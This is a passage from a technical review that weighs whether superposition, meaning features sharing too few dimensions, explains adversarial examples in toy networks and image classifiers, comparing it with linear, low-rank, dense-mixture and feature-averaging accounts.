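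A reader replied that the objection doesn't apply to the networks Elhage and colleagues studied. Those networks use the same matrix for encoding and decoding, and have to reproduce their inputs at the right size. Doubling $W$ would make the values passed to the output ReLU four times too large, apart from the bias, and ruin the reconstruction, so the task fixes the scale of the weights. Elhage and colleagues also define a finer measure, the share of a dimension each feature gets, which doesn't depend on scale and broadly agrees with the simple count. The reader accepted that the simple count doesn't carry over to other kinds of network, and Casper, who had overlooked the shared matrix, welcomed the clarification.

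Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached much the same conclusion by experiment. They trained 100 reconstruction networks that compress 20 features into 5 dimensions. The simple count, calculated from the networks' own weights, had a correlation of 0.99 with the visible interference. In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so they also tried to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split a layer's activations into sparsely active parts. When they calculated the count from the autoencoder's weights, they got values of 0.1 to 0.7, but the values should have been 1 to 4.

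They propose a measure based on use instead of weights. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all the activation in the autoencoder, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. Forty equally active features count as 40, but if a few of them account for most of the activation, the total is much lower. This measure still had a correlation of 0.94 when Bereska and colleagues calculated it from the autoencoder. In trained image classifiers, they found that adversarial training sometimes raised it, unlike in the toy networks.

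Casper's objection therefore rules out using the same count on ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't undermine the toy results. Casper also pointed out that a correlation could have another cause, such as attackers having more features to exploit. In the toy networks, this is hard to separate from superposition because the extra features create the interference. Neither kind of count includes the interference pattern, so neither can distinguish a harmless arrangement from a dangerous one with the same number of features.

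### Do real attacks on toy classifiers follow the formula?

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on the largest-total task and attacked them with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.2. They measured the cosine similarity between each successful attack and the attack the formula predicts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the decoder left the two larger results unchanged.

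The formula clearly describes what PGD does, but this is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. In a linear network, the gradient of the loss is always a mixture of the directions that the formula gives for different pairs of classes, so an attack that follows the gradient should come close to one of these directions whether or not the features overlap.

Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a slightly harder test of the prediction. With 90 classes and a budget of 0.1, SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, had a similarity of 0.79 to the prediction. Square Attack, which only tries changes and keeps those that help, had 0.55.

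An independent replication limits this evidence by showing that attacks can match the formula even when they fail. Second Look Research, a group that repeats published experiments, reran the toy study in 2026 as part of the project behind *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, its set of trained image classifiers. It found similarities of 1.00 for all three sizes. The group thinks these were higher than the original results because it let PGD continue to the best perturbation it could find, while the original attack stopped as soon as the answer changed. When the group attacked networks with as many dimensions as classes, the attacks failed even though they matched the formula just as well.

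Two other experiments connect attack success to interference more directly. Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts. Second Look Research attacked every ordered pair of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often on pairs with stronger interference. The pattern of interference therefore helps predict which classes an attacker can confuse, as well as how vulnerable the network is overall.

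### What happens as more classes share the space?

The clearest toy evidence comes from raising the superposition pressure, $k/m$. Stevinson and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at 2 or 5 and added classes. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an L2 budget of 0.2, with the replication's figures beside the originals:

| Pressure, k/m | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
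|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

In every column, robust accuracy falls as the pressure rises. Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could itself lower robust accuracy, but this can't explain the difference between the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions and the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions. The network with more classes was more robust, with 87.2% robust accuracy compared with 11.1% in the original study, and 70.5% compared with 18.7% in the replication.

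The replicators attribute the gaps between the two studies to differences in training and attack strength. They trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made the two-dimensional networks more robust. Their PGD attack started from random positions, took larger steps and restarted five times. The original paper describes restarts, but its released code doesn't include this stronger attack. When the replicators ran the released code, robust accuracy in 5 dimensions rose from 95.0% to 97.0% as the pressure increased from 1 to 2. With the stronger attack, it fell from 97.3% to 70.5%. The original figures for 5 dimensions may therefore be too high at moderate pressure.

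The replication did not support a secondary claim by Stevinson and colleagues, that more dimensions make a network more robust at equal pressure. Their figures support this claim at pressures of 2, 3 and 4, but not at 1. In the replication, networks with five dimensions were less robust than networks with two at pressures of 1 and 2, about as robust at 3, and more robust only at 4.

### Are networks without superposition immune?

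If interference were the only weakness of these networks, they should have no adversarial examples when every class has its own dimension ($k = m$). Stevinson and colleagues report that none of 1,000 attempts succeeded in this condition at any budget they tried. But they also report robust accuracy of 98.7% in 2 dimensions and 92.0% in 5 for the same condition, so the networks misclassified 1.3% and 8.0% of the attacked inputs.

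Part of the difference may come from inputs that the network misclassified before the attack. These lower robust accuracy, but they count as successful attacks only if the attack changes the answer. Stevinson and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy on clean inputs, so these mistakes could explain all of the missing 1.3%. They could explain less than 5 of the missing 8 percentage points if that accuracy also applies to the five-dimensional networks.

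The robust accuracy figures probably don't count attacks that changed the true class, since counting them would have lowered the figures much further. If one input is active and its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 0.2 can change the true class whenever the strength is below 0.28, which happens 28% of the time.

More likely, some of the trained networks were imperfect. Having enough dimensions allows a network to use orthogonal directions, but training may not find them exactly, and 5,000 steps may have been too few. The directions also have to be equally strong. Suppose that two classes are perfectly orthogonal, so there is no superposition, but the readout for class 2 is 10% too large. The input (0.5, 0.45) gives readouts of 0.5 and 0.495, so the network correctly chooses class 1. The adversarial input (0.49, 0.46) gives 0.49 and 0.506, so the network chooses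 class 2 although the true class is still 1.

Attacks should thus never succeed when the directions are perfectly orthogonal and equally scaled, but the published robust accuracies don't show that trained networks reach this ideal. The replication came closer, with robust accuracy of 100% in 2 dimensions and 97.3% in 5. Giving each class its own dimension removes most of the vulnerability in these networks, and any that remains must have another source, such as incomplete training.

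## Does interference explain attacks on trained image classifiers?

Nobody has a full list of the features in a network that classifies photographs, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the classification head (the last layer of weights), where each direction belongs to a named class. As in their toy networks, the score $z_c$ for class $c$ is the inner product of the class direction $w_c$ with the activation vector $h$.

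### Two profiles of an attack

The main experiments used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between the patches. Each network had 12 layers and 384 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer of $m$ dimensions just before the head, which let them set the superposition pressure, $k/m$. They trained five networks from scratch for each value of $m$ and attacked them with PGD at a max-norm limit of 2/255.

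For each successful attack, they compared two lists that have one number per class. The input profile estimates how much the perturbation $\delta$ changes each class's score, using the gradients at the original image:

$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

The latent profile uses only the weights of the head. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, it is

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

If $r_c$ is positive, moving the activation vector from $s$ towards $t$ also raises the score for class $c$. In one example, an attack that changed the classifier's output from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the latent profile predicted.

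Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between the two profiles and left out the source and target classes. Every attack raises the target's score relative to the source's, so including these two would have inflated the result. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives the mean correlations:

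| Network and images | k/m = 5 | k/m = 3.3 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
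| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

In every row, the correlation falls as the layer gets wider. Poor accuracy in the networks with narrow layers doesn't explain this. The vision transformer with a two-dimensional layer classified only 58.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the ResNet-50 with the same layer reached 94.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at about 83% for all four widths while its correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

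### Why some correlation follows from the chain rule

A high correlation is less surprising than it looks. Let $J$ be the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each pixel value on each coordinate of $h$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score for class $c$ is $J^\top w_c$. A one-step L2 attack that raises $z_t - z_s$ as fast as possible follows $J^\top(w_t - w_s)$, so its input profile is

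$$a_c \propto w_c^\top \left(J J^\top\right)(w_t - w_s)$$

This is the latent profile with the matrix $JJ^\top$ inserted, which describes how easily pixel changes can move the activation vector in each direction. If they can move it equally easily in all directions, the two profiles are proportional and their correlation is 1. The argument applies to any network that is roughly linear over the distance of the attack, whether fragile or robust. It still holds when the source and target classes are left out.

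In a two-dimensional layer, the correlation is very unlikely to be low. If ten class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, and pixel changes could move the activation vector twice as far along one axis as along the other, the correlation for the one-step attack would still be about 0.7 or higher for any pair of classes. The class directions in the CIFAR-10 transformers seem to have been close to evenly spaced, since their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.61, the same as for even spacing.

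The low correlation in wide layers has a similar explanation. In ten dimensions, ten class directions can all overlap equally, like the three at 120 degrees in the toy example. When they do, $w_c \cdot w_t$ equals $w_c \cdot w_s$ for every other class, so the latent profile is zero except at the source and target, which leaves no pattern to correlate with. The CIFAR-10 transformers with ten-dimensional layers had an average overlap of 0.12, close to the 0.11 of the equal arrangement. Much of the fall in correlation from 0.89 to 0.16 could therefore come from the geometry of the head alone.

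Still, the geometry of the head partly predicts how real attacks disturb uninvolved classes. PGD takes 50 steps through a nonlinear network, and the Jacobian could have distorted the latent profile too much for this prediction to work, especially in the 20-dimensional layer for CIFAR-100.

But the correlation cannot show that interference makes attacks easier, because it does not depend on the gradients' scale. Halving all of a network's gradients would roughly double the perturbation an attacker needs but leave the correlation unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also concludes that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that the evidence from deep networks consists of correlations with overlap in the head.

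It is also unclear whether overlap between classes counts as interference between features. The directions for "cat" and "dog" may overlap because both classes depend on a feature for fur, even if the layer has enough dimensions to keep them apart. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes did tend to have similar directions. They then fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs, and it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were about evenly spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. They suggest that the pattern in the earlier networks reflected which classes those networks confused.

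### Do narrow layers make attacks easier?

Robust accuracy is a more direct test of cost. Stevinson and colleagues measured it for the CIFAR-10 transformers at 2/255, along with accuracy on images degraded by 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy:

| k/m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Robust share of clean accuracy |
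|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 3.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy barely changes. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a side effect of too little capacity. That seems right, but the same results are hard to explain by interference. Average overlap between class directions fell about fivefold from the narrowest layer to the widest, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Relative to clean accuracy, robust accuracy was slightly higher in the networks with the most overlap. In the toy networks, by contrast, robust accuracy fell steeply as the pressure toward superposition rose.

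The comparison is imperfect. The narrow networks classify fewer clean images correctly, and the ones they get right may be the easiest, which are probably also harder to attack. Testing with a single perturbation budget may also hide differences in how large a perturbation each network can withstand.

More importantly, the narrow layer controls overlap only at the end of the network. The 12 layers before it may represent many overlapping features whatever the narrow layer's width, and Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. The results are therefore evidence against overlap in the head mostly determining how large a perturbation an attack needs, but interference in earlier layers could still matter.

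### Weight decay and low-rank networks

Overlap can also increase without a narrow layer. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, tends to reduce the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 transformers with increasing weight decay and no added layer. They estimated the effective dimension by counting the principal components, or orthogonal directions of greatest variance, needed to account for 95% of the variance.

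| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that ordinary regularisation can produce the same effects as a narrow layer and may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. The results support the first claim, but testing the second would require measuring robustness, and they measured only dimensions and correlations in this experiment. The Jacobian argument applies here too, because the two profiles have fewer ways to differ when the activations vary in fewer directions.

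Crowding also doesn't fully match the measured correlations. Ten classes can overlap equally in nine dimensions, which would do no harm, yet the correlation was already 0.68 at an effective dimension of 9. It was only 0.16 in the networks with an added ten-dimensional layer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because effective dimension ignores 5% of the variance, but weight decay probably changed more than the available space.

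*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how weight matrices scale their inputs, rather than on overlapping features. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it scales its input in different directions, and their squares add up to the sum of its squared weights. If that sum is 1 and is spread equally over 100 directions, the matrix multiplies each by 0.1. If it is spread equally over only four, the matrix multiplies each by 0.5, so an attacker who finds one of them gets five times the effect.

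Barsbey and colleagues proved an upper bound on a whole network's sensitivity that reflects this concentration. They also found that making networks more compressible in several ways made them easier to attack, even with adversarial training. The prediction is less clear for weight decay, which concentrates the weights but also shrinks them, and smaller weights amplify a perturbation less.

Stevinson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the compressibility study, reply that a low-rank account cannot predict which perturbation will succeed, because two networks of the same rank can have different interference patterns. This is a good argument about the direction of an attack, but amplification directly affects how large a perturbation an attacker needs, whether or not features overlap.

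### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition in ImageNet classifiers. Each autoencoder turned a layer's activation vector into a list of numbers eight times as long, most of them zero, and rebuilt the vector by adding up learned directions, each weighted by one of those numbers.

The networks were ResNet-18 models, trained normally or adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the outputs of the four main stages, allowing each autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At every sparsity level, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks.

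Gorton and Lewis interpreted a lower error as a sign of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features to model, more of them are active at once, and its overlapping directions are harder to tell apart. They standardised the activations so that differences in scale would not distort the comparison. They wrote that they knew of no change in a network, other than less superposition, that would lower the error.

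One possible explanation is that robust networks discard information. Activations that vary in fewer directions are easier to rebuild, regardless of how much the features overlap. Standardising each coordinate separately does not rule this out, because if all the coordinates rise and fall together, a single direction is still enough to rebuild them.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gives a toy example of such a loss. Elimadi used the same reconstruction task as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two sparsest levels. Robust training thus reduced superposition by leaving fewer features to represent.

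The setup made this outcome likely. The budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1 or more, and a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature. Elimadi did not test the explanation on real networks, but it shows that robustness and low superposition can occur together because both result from discarding features.

Further evidence comes from a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text with and without attacks on its word representations. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the copy trained with attacks (the robust copy) with 2.65% less error than those of the ordinary copy. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the robust copy had 1,196 active autoencoder features,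 26% fewer than the ordinary copy's 1,612.

The reconstruction result therefore isn't limited to images. But Elimadi also measured, without an autoencoder, how quickly the variance falls from the highest-variance direction to the others. It fell faster with stronger adversarial training, so the robust models concentrated their variance in fewer directions, which alone could make their activations easier to reconstruct.

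Bereska and colleagues got a different result with their entropy-based count of features. In ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the count by up to half in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in deep ones. The rise disappeared when they made the networks a quarter as wide. In smaller networks, adversarial training could double the count on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

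They propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with a demanding task has to drop some. This could reconcile the two ResNet-18 results, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. It would also mean that networks can become robust without reducing their number of features. The proposal doesn't settle whether interference falls, because the entropy-based feature count ignores the angles between features.

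### Why attacked images activate more features

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features slightly. The table gives averages over 100,000 images:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
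| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The large increase in the last stage, from 126 to 351, occurred only with PGD. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps better exploits interference that builds up from layer to layer. Under a simple version of this idea, the one-step attack should exploit interference too, but it activated only two more features than clean images did.

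PGD may also increase the number of active features just by making the activations larger. It often continues after the classifier's answer has changed, and the autoencoder's biases keep features with weak readings inactive. A feature with a reading of 0.3 and a bias of −0.5 is inactive, but doubling the whole activation vector, which doesn't change its direction, raises the reading to 0.6 and activates the feature.

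Attacked images may also produce activations unlike any in the autoencoder's training data, and the autoencoder may need many features to approximate them. Bereska and colleagues warn that researchers should train an autoencoder on data that matches the inputs they will use it on, because a mismatch can bias the count. An increase in active features would then show that the activations are unusual, but not that interference is the cause.

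Stevinson and colleagues checked a different network, the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They took images that the network classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with an autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers they tested, the network still classified 99% of clean images correctly and at most 2% of attacked ones. In the last layer, the figures were 86% and 11%.

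The reconstructions therefore kept most of what made the attacks work, so autoencoders trained on ordinary images are of some use on attacked ones. But a good reconstruction can use the wrong features, or too many of them. Stevinson and colleagues describe their comparison of features on clean and attacked images as preliminary.

Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four stages in their ResNet-18 as 256 to 2,048. This fits ResNet-50, whereas the widths of a standard ResNet-18 run from 64 to 512. This may only be a mistake in the description, but the widths matter for comparing the number of features with the number of available dimensions.

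### Changing superposition directly

All the ResNet-18 comparisons test whether changing robustness changes the features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. The narrow-layer experiment came closest to this, but it altered only the last part of the network, and robust accuracy barely changed.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compared classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Classifiers with monosemantic units, which each respond to one concept, did better on a range of robustness tasks than those with polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. This supports the superposition account only indirectly because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating a set of orthogonal feature directions can make every unit polysemantic without making the features overlap.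 A method that makes units easier to interpret may therefore leave interference unchanged.

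## Does interference add anything to the linear explanation?

The clearest evidence that interference causes adversarial examples comes from toy networks, but the attacks on those networks are ordinary gradient attacks. Superposition may therefore be a separate explanation or just the linear explanation in different words.

### The best attack is the gradient

In the linear toy network that Stevinson and colleagues studied, with encoder $W_e$ and decoder rows $w_c$, an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ has to raise the gap

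$$z_t - z_s = (w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e x = g \cdot x, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The gap is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its gradient with respect to the input is $g$. $g$ is also the attack direction that Stevinson and colleagues derived from the overlap between class directions. Multiplying the encoder and decoder gives a single matrix, from which an attacker could read $g$ without knowing that the network has a narrow layer.

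Under a max-norm budget ε, the best attack is the fast gradient sign method, which raises the gap by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, as Goodfellow and colleagues found for any linear classifier. Interference therefore adds nothing to the linear explanation of how to construct attacks or calculate their effect.

Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the linear one. They write that linearity lets gradient attacks work, but "vulnerability stems from which directions are sensitive", and the geometry of superposition determines those directions. The linear explanation takes a network's weights as given, so superposition could help explain why the weights take the values they do.

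### Weights on irrelevant inputs

In the earlier example with four classes in two dimensions, only the first two inputs determine which of classes 1 and 2 has the larger value. If every class had its own dimension, the network would compute the gap between their scores with the weights (−1, 1, 0, 0). With only two dimensions, the weights are (−1, 1, 1, −1). The last two weights come entirely from interference, and they double the sum of the absolute weights from 2 to 4. An attacker with a max-norm budget can therefore change this gap by up to twice as much, with no extra effect on the true class.

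The two weight vectors are 45 degrees apart, so the boundary is tilted, like those Tanay and Griffin describe. It tilts because two dimensions cannot keep four classes apart. Overfitting is not the cause, since the data contain no noise.

Superposition can also be harmless. When three classes are at 120 degrees to one another, the gradient of the gap between classes 1 and 2 has weights (−1.5, 1.5, 0). Interference makes the weights larger without changing their direction, and the irrelevant third input still has a weight of zero. Overlapping directions therefore create adversarial examples in these networks only when they put weight on inputs that should not matter.

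### How much does crowding add?

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect in larger networks. Suppose that $k$ features have random directions of length 1 in a layer of $m$ dimensions. The reading for feature $j$ has a weight of 1 on feature $j$ itself and a weight of $v_j \cdot v_i$ on each other feature $i$. For random directions, these inner products have a mean square of $1/m$ and a mean absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$. The length of the weight vector and the sum of its absolute weights are therefore about

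$$\|w\|_2 \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{k-1}{m}}, \qquad \|w\|_1 \approx 1 + (k-1)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}$$

For the 100 features and 20 dimensions in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, the length is about 2.4 and the sum is about 18.7. Without superposition, both would be 1, because the reading would depend only on its own feature. Superposition therefore lets an attacker change the reading about 2.4 times as much with an L2 budget and about 18.7 times as much with a max-norm budget.

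As with pixels, a perturbation with max-norm ε changes the reading by 18.7ε only if it matches the sign of every weight. With random signs, the change would typically be 2.4ε. Superposition leaves the number of inputs at 100 but raises the mean absolute weight from 0.01 to 0.19.

Superposition pressure, $k/m$, almost completely determines the L2 effect, but not the max-norm effect. With 10,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, the pressure is still 5 and the length of the weight vector is still about 2.4, but the sum of the absolute weights is about 179. So under a max-norm budget, the effects of crowding and of having many inputs multiply.

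A trained network's feature directions are not random, and training can reduce one of these effects more easily than the other. If all $k$ directions have length 1, the root-mean-square length of the weight vectors is at least $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, only slightly less than with random directions. The sum of the absolute weights depends much more on how the directions are arranged. For 40 features in 20 dimensions, it is about 8 with random directions but only 2 if the features form antipodal pairs, because each feature then interferes with just one other.

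The estimate also assumes that the attacker can lower a feature as easily as raise it. In the toy data, features cannot go below zero, and on sparse inputs most of them are already zero. An attacker who wants to raise a reading can then use only the positive weights, which reduces the estimate from 18.7 to about 10. A bias and a ReLU may remove some of the remaining effect.

These figures don't apply directly to photographs. The toy networks take the features themselves as inputs, so the budget limits the change to each feature. In an image classifier, it limits the change to each pixel, and one pixel can affect many features.

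### Each without the other

The two explanations differ, because linear vulnerability can occur without superposition, and superposition can do harm even when inputs are not high-dimensional.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It computed one score directly from 784 pixels, with no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet the fast gradient sign method made it misclassify almost every image. They point out that such a model cannot resist these attacks, because its output would have to stay almost constant near each training image and still differ between images of different classes. A weighted sum cannot do both because its slope is the same everywhere.

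Interference can also create adversarial examples when there are very few inputs. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional layer on seven classes, with one input for each class. In one of their examples, PGD changed an input of class 2 so that the network assigned it to class 6, although the true class was still 2. If the seven class directions are evenly spaced and one input is active at a strength of 1, a perturbation of L2 length 0.31 can change the network's answer, while changing the true class takes a perturbation of length 0.71.

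That perturbation is nearly half as large as one that would change the true class. Attacks on photographs can succeed with far smaller changes, of one or two brightness steps per pixel. Interference can therefore produce adversarial examples without high dimension, but high dimension probably helps explain why perturbations of photographs can be so small.

A supporter of the superposition account could reply that superposition does affect logistic regression, because the pixels hold overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. If the features of a handwritten digit are its strokes and loops, there are far more possible features than the 784 pixels, and their pixel patterns overlap, so a classifier that detects one stroke will also respond to others.

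This reply has some force, but overlap in the pixels cannot explain why one linear classifier is fragile and another is not when both use the same images, because the patterns overlap equally for both. Tanay and Griffin's two classifiers for black-and-white images differed only in regularisation, yet only one was easy to fool.

The reply also makes the hypothesis much less specific. If every overlap between pixel patterns counts as superposition, almost any image classifier has it, however many dimensions its layers have. The hypothesis would no longer link vulnerability to crowding inside the network, which is the link the toy experiments tested.

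### Dense mixtures

Weights inside a network can mix features even without crowding. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied data in which every feature could easily have its own direction. Each input is a $d$-dimensional sum of a few of $d$ orthogonal features, sometimes with added noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the active features, and all features have similar influence. The network has one hidden layer, with more ReLU units than features.

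Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives this network almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under attack. Neither unlimited training data nor much longer training removes the problem. The proof also describes what the hidden units learn. If $s$ features are active on a typical input, many units end up with weights of roughly the form

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{s}{d} \sum_{i \ne j} \pm M_i$$

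where $M_j$ is the direction of one feature and the sum covers all the others. Constant factors are left out, and each sign follows the feature's influence on the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which about 28 are active on a typical input. Each weight in the mixture is then about 0.003. An ordinary input activates so few features that the mixture hardly affects the unit's output, but a perturbation can change all 10,000 features slightly, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's weight. Relative to its length, such a perturbation affects the mixture about 100 times as much as an ordinary input does.

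Units come to mix features because gradient descent makes many small local improvements. Each step moves a unit's weights towards anything that correlates with the label. The weighted sum of all the features correlates with the label, so every unit picks up a little of it, even if the unit would work better as a detector for a single feature. This would happen even if every unit started out detecting only one feature. The mixture barely affects clean inputs, so ordinary training does little to remove it.

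Allen-Zhu and Li chose orthogonal features to show that the mixing comes from gradient descent and not from overlap between the features. But the result looks much like superposition, because in both cases a unit or readout has one large weight for its own feature and many small weights for others. Finding this pattern in a real network would therefore not show that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

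They also proved that adversarial training can remove the dense mixtures with only small changes to the weights, and found signs of this in real networks. A ResNet-34 trained normally on CIFAR-10 had more than 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Further training on attacked images raised its robust accuracy above 42% and kept its clean accuracy above 65%, while most units' weights kept nearly the same direction. The theorem shows less about the size of the problem. It guarantees that an adversarially trained network withstands larger perturbations than those that defeat a normally trained one, but the guaranteed difference grows only as a small power of the number of active features.

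### A robust network that training does not find

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer can represent a robust classifier, but training may not find it. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that this happens for data made of $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a single label, positive or negative. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions and are nearly orthogonal. The number of clusters has to be small relative to $d$, so the network has room to represent each cluster separately.

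A simple example with 25 exactly orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions shows the difference between a robust and a fragile solution. Each cluster centre has length 100, and the example leaves out the noise around the centres.

- A robust network has one ReLU unit for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the unit inactive on all other clusters. At a cluster's centre, only one unit is active. The output there has size 2 and a slope of 0.04, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 50 to change its sign.
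- A linear classifier can instead add up the positive centres and subtract the negative ones. If its output at each centre has size 1, its weight vector has length 0.05, so a perturbation of length 20 is enough.

To fool the linear classifier, the attacker moves the input by only 4 units along each of the 25 cluster directions. Each move changes the output by 0.04, and together they change it by 1. Most of these moves don't affect the robust network's output because the units for the other clusters are inactive.

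Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps produces networks with the linear classifier's weakness. Once such a network fits the training data well enough, it converges to a solution that classifies new points correctly but is sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at once. If each label has a sizeable share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the network's answer on almost every point, although a network exists that withstands perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d}$. The result holds for any number of hidden units, so widening the layer does not remove the weakness, even though it would relieve superposition.

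### Do finer labels help?

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied such a network with exactly orthogonal clusters, training only the hidden layer from very small random weights. They proved that each hidden unit learns approximately the average of all the cluster centres in the class, positive or negative, that its output supports. This averaging makes the network vulnerable to perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$.

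Li and colleagues then changed the labels so that the network learned which cluster each point came from, instead of only whether it was positive or negative. They proved that each hidden unit then learns a single cluster centre. Adding up the probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones turns this network back into a two-class classifier, which withstands perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d}$. No classifier can do better by more than a constant factor. Gradient descent finds this robust network even though a fragile one can also fit the cluster labels perfectly.

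The theorems require the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which suggests on the order of ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. Li and colleagues nevertheless found the same two kinds of weights in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

They also tested real images, dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and training one ResNet-18 on the group labels and another on the ten original labels. They scored both networks only on whether the predicted group was correct. As the attack's L2 budget grew, the network trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy under PGD. A similar test on odd and even MNIST digits gave the same result. The comparison used only PGD, which can overestimate robustness, so a stronger attack might narrow the difference.

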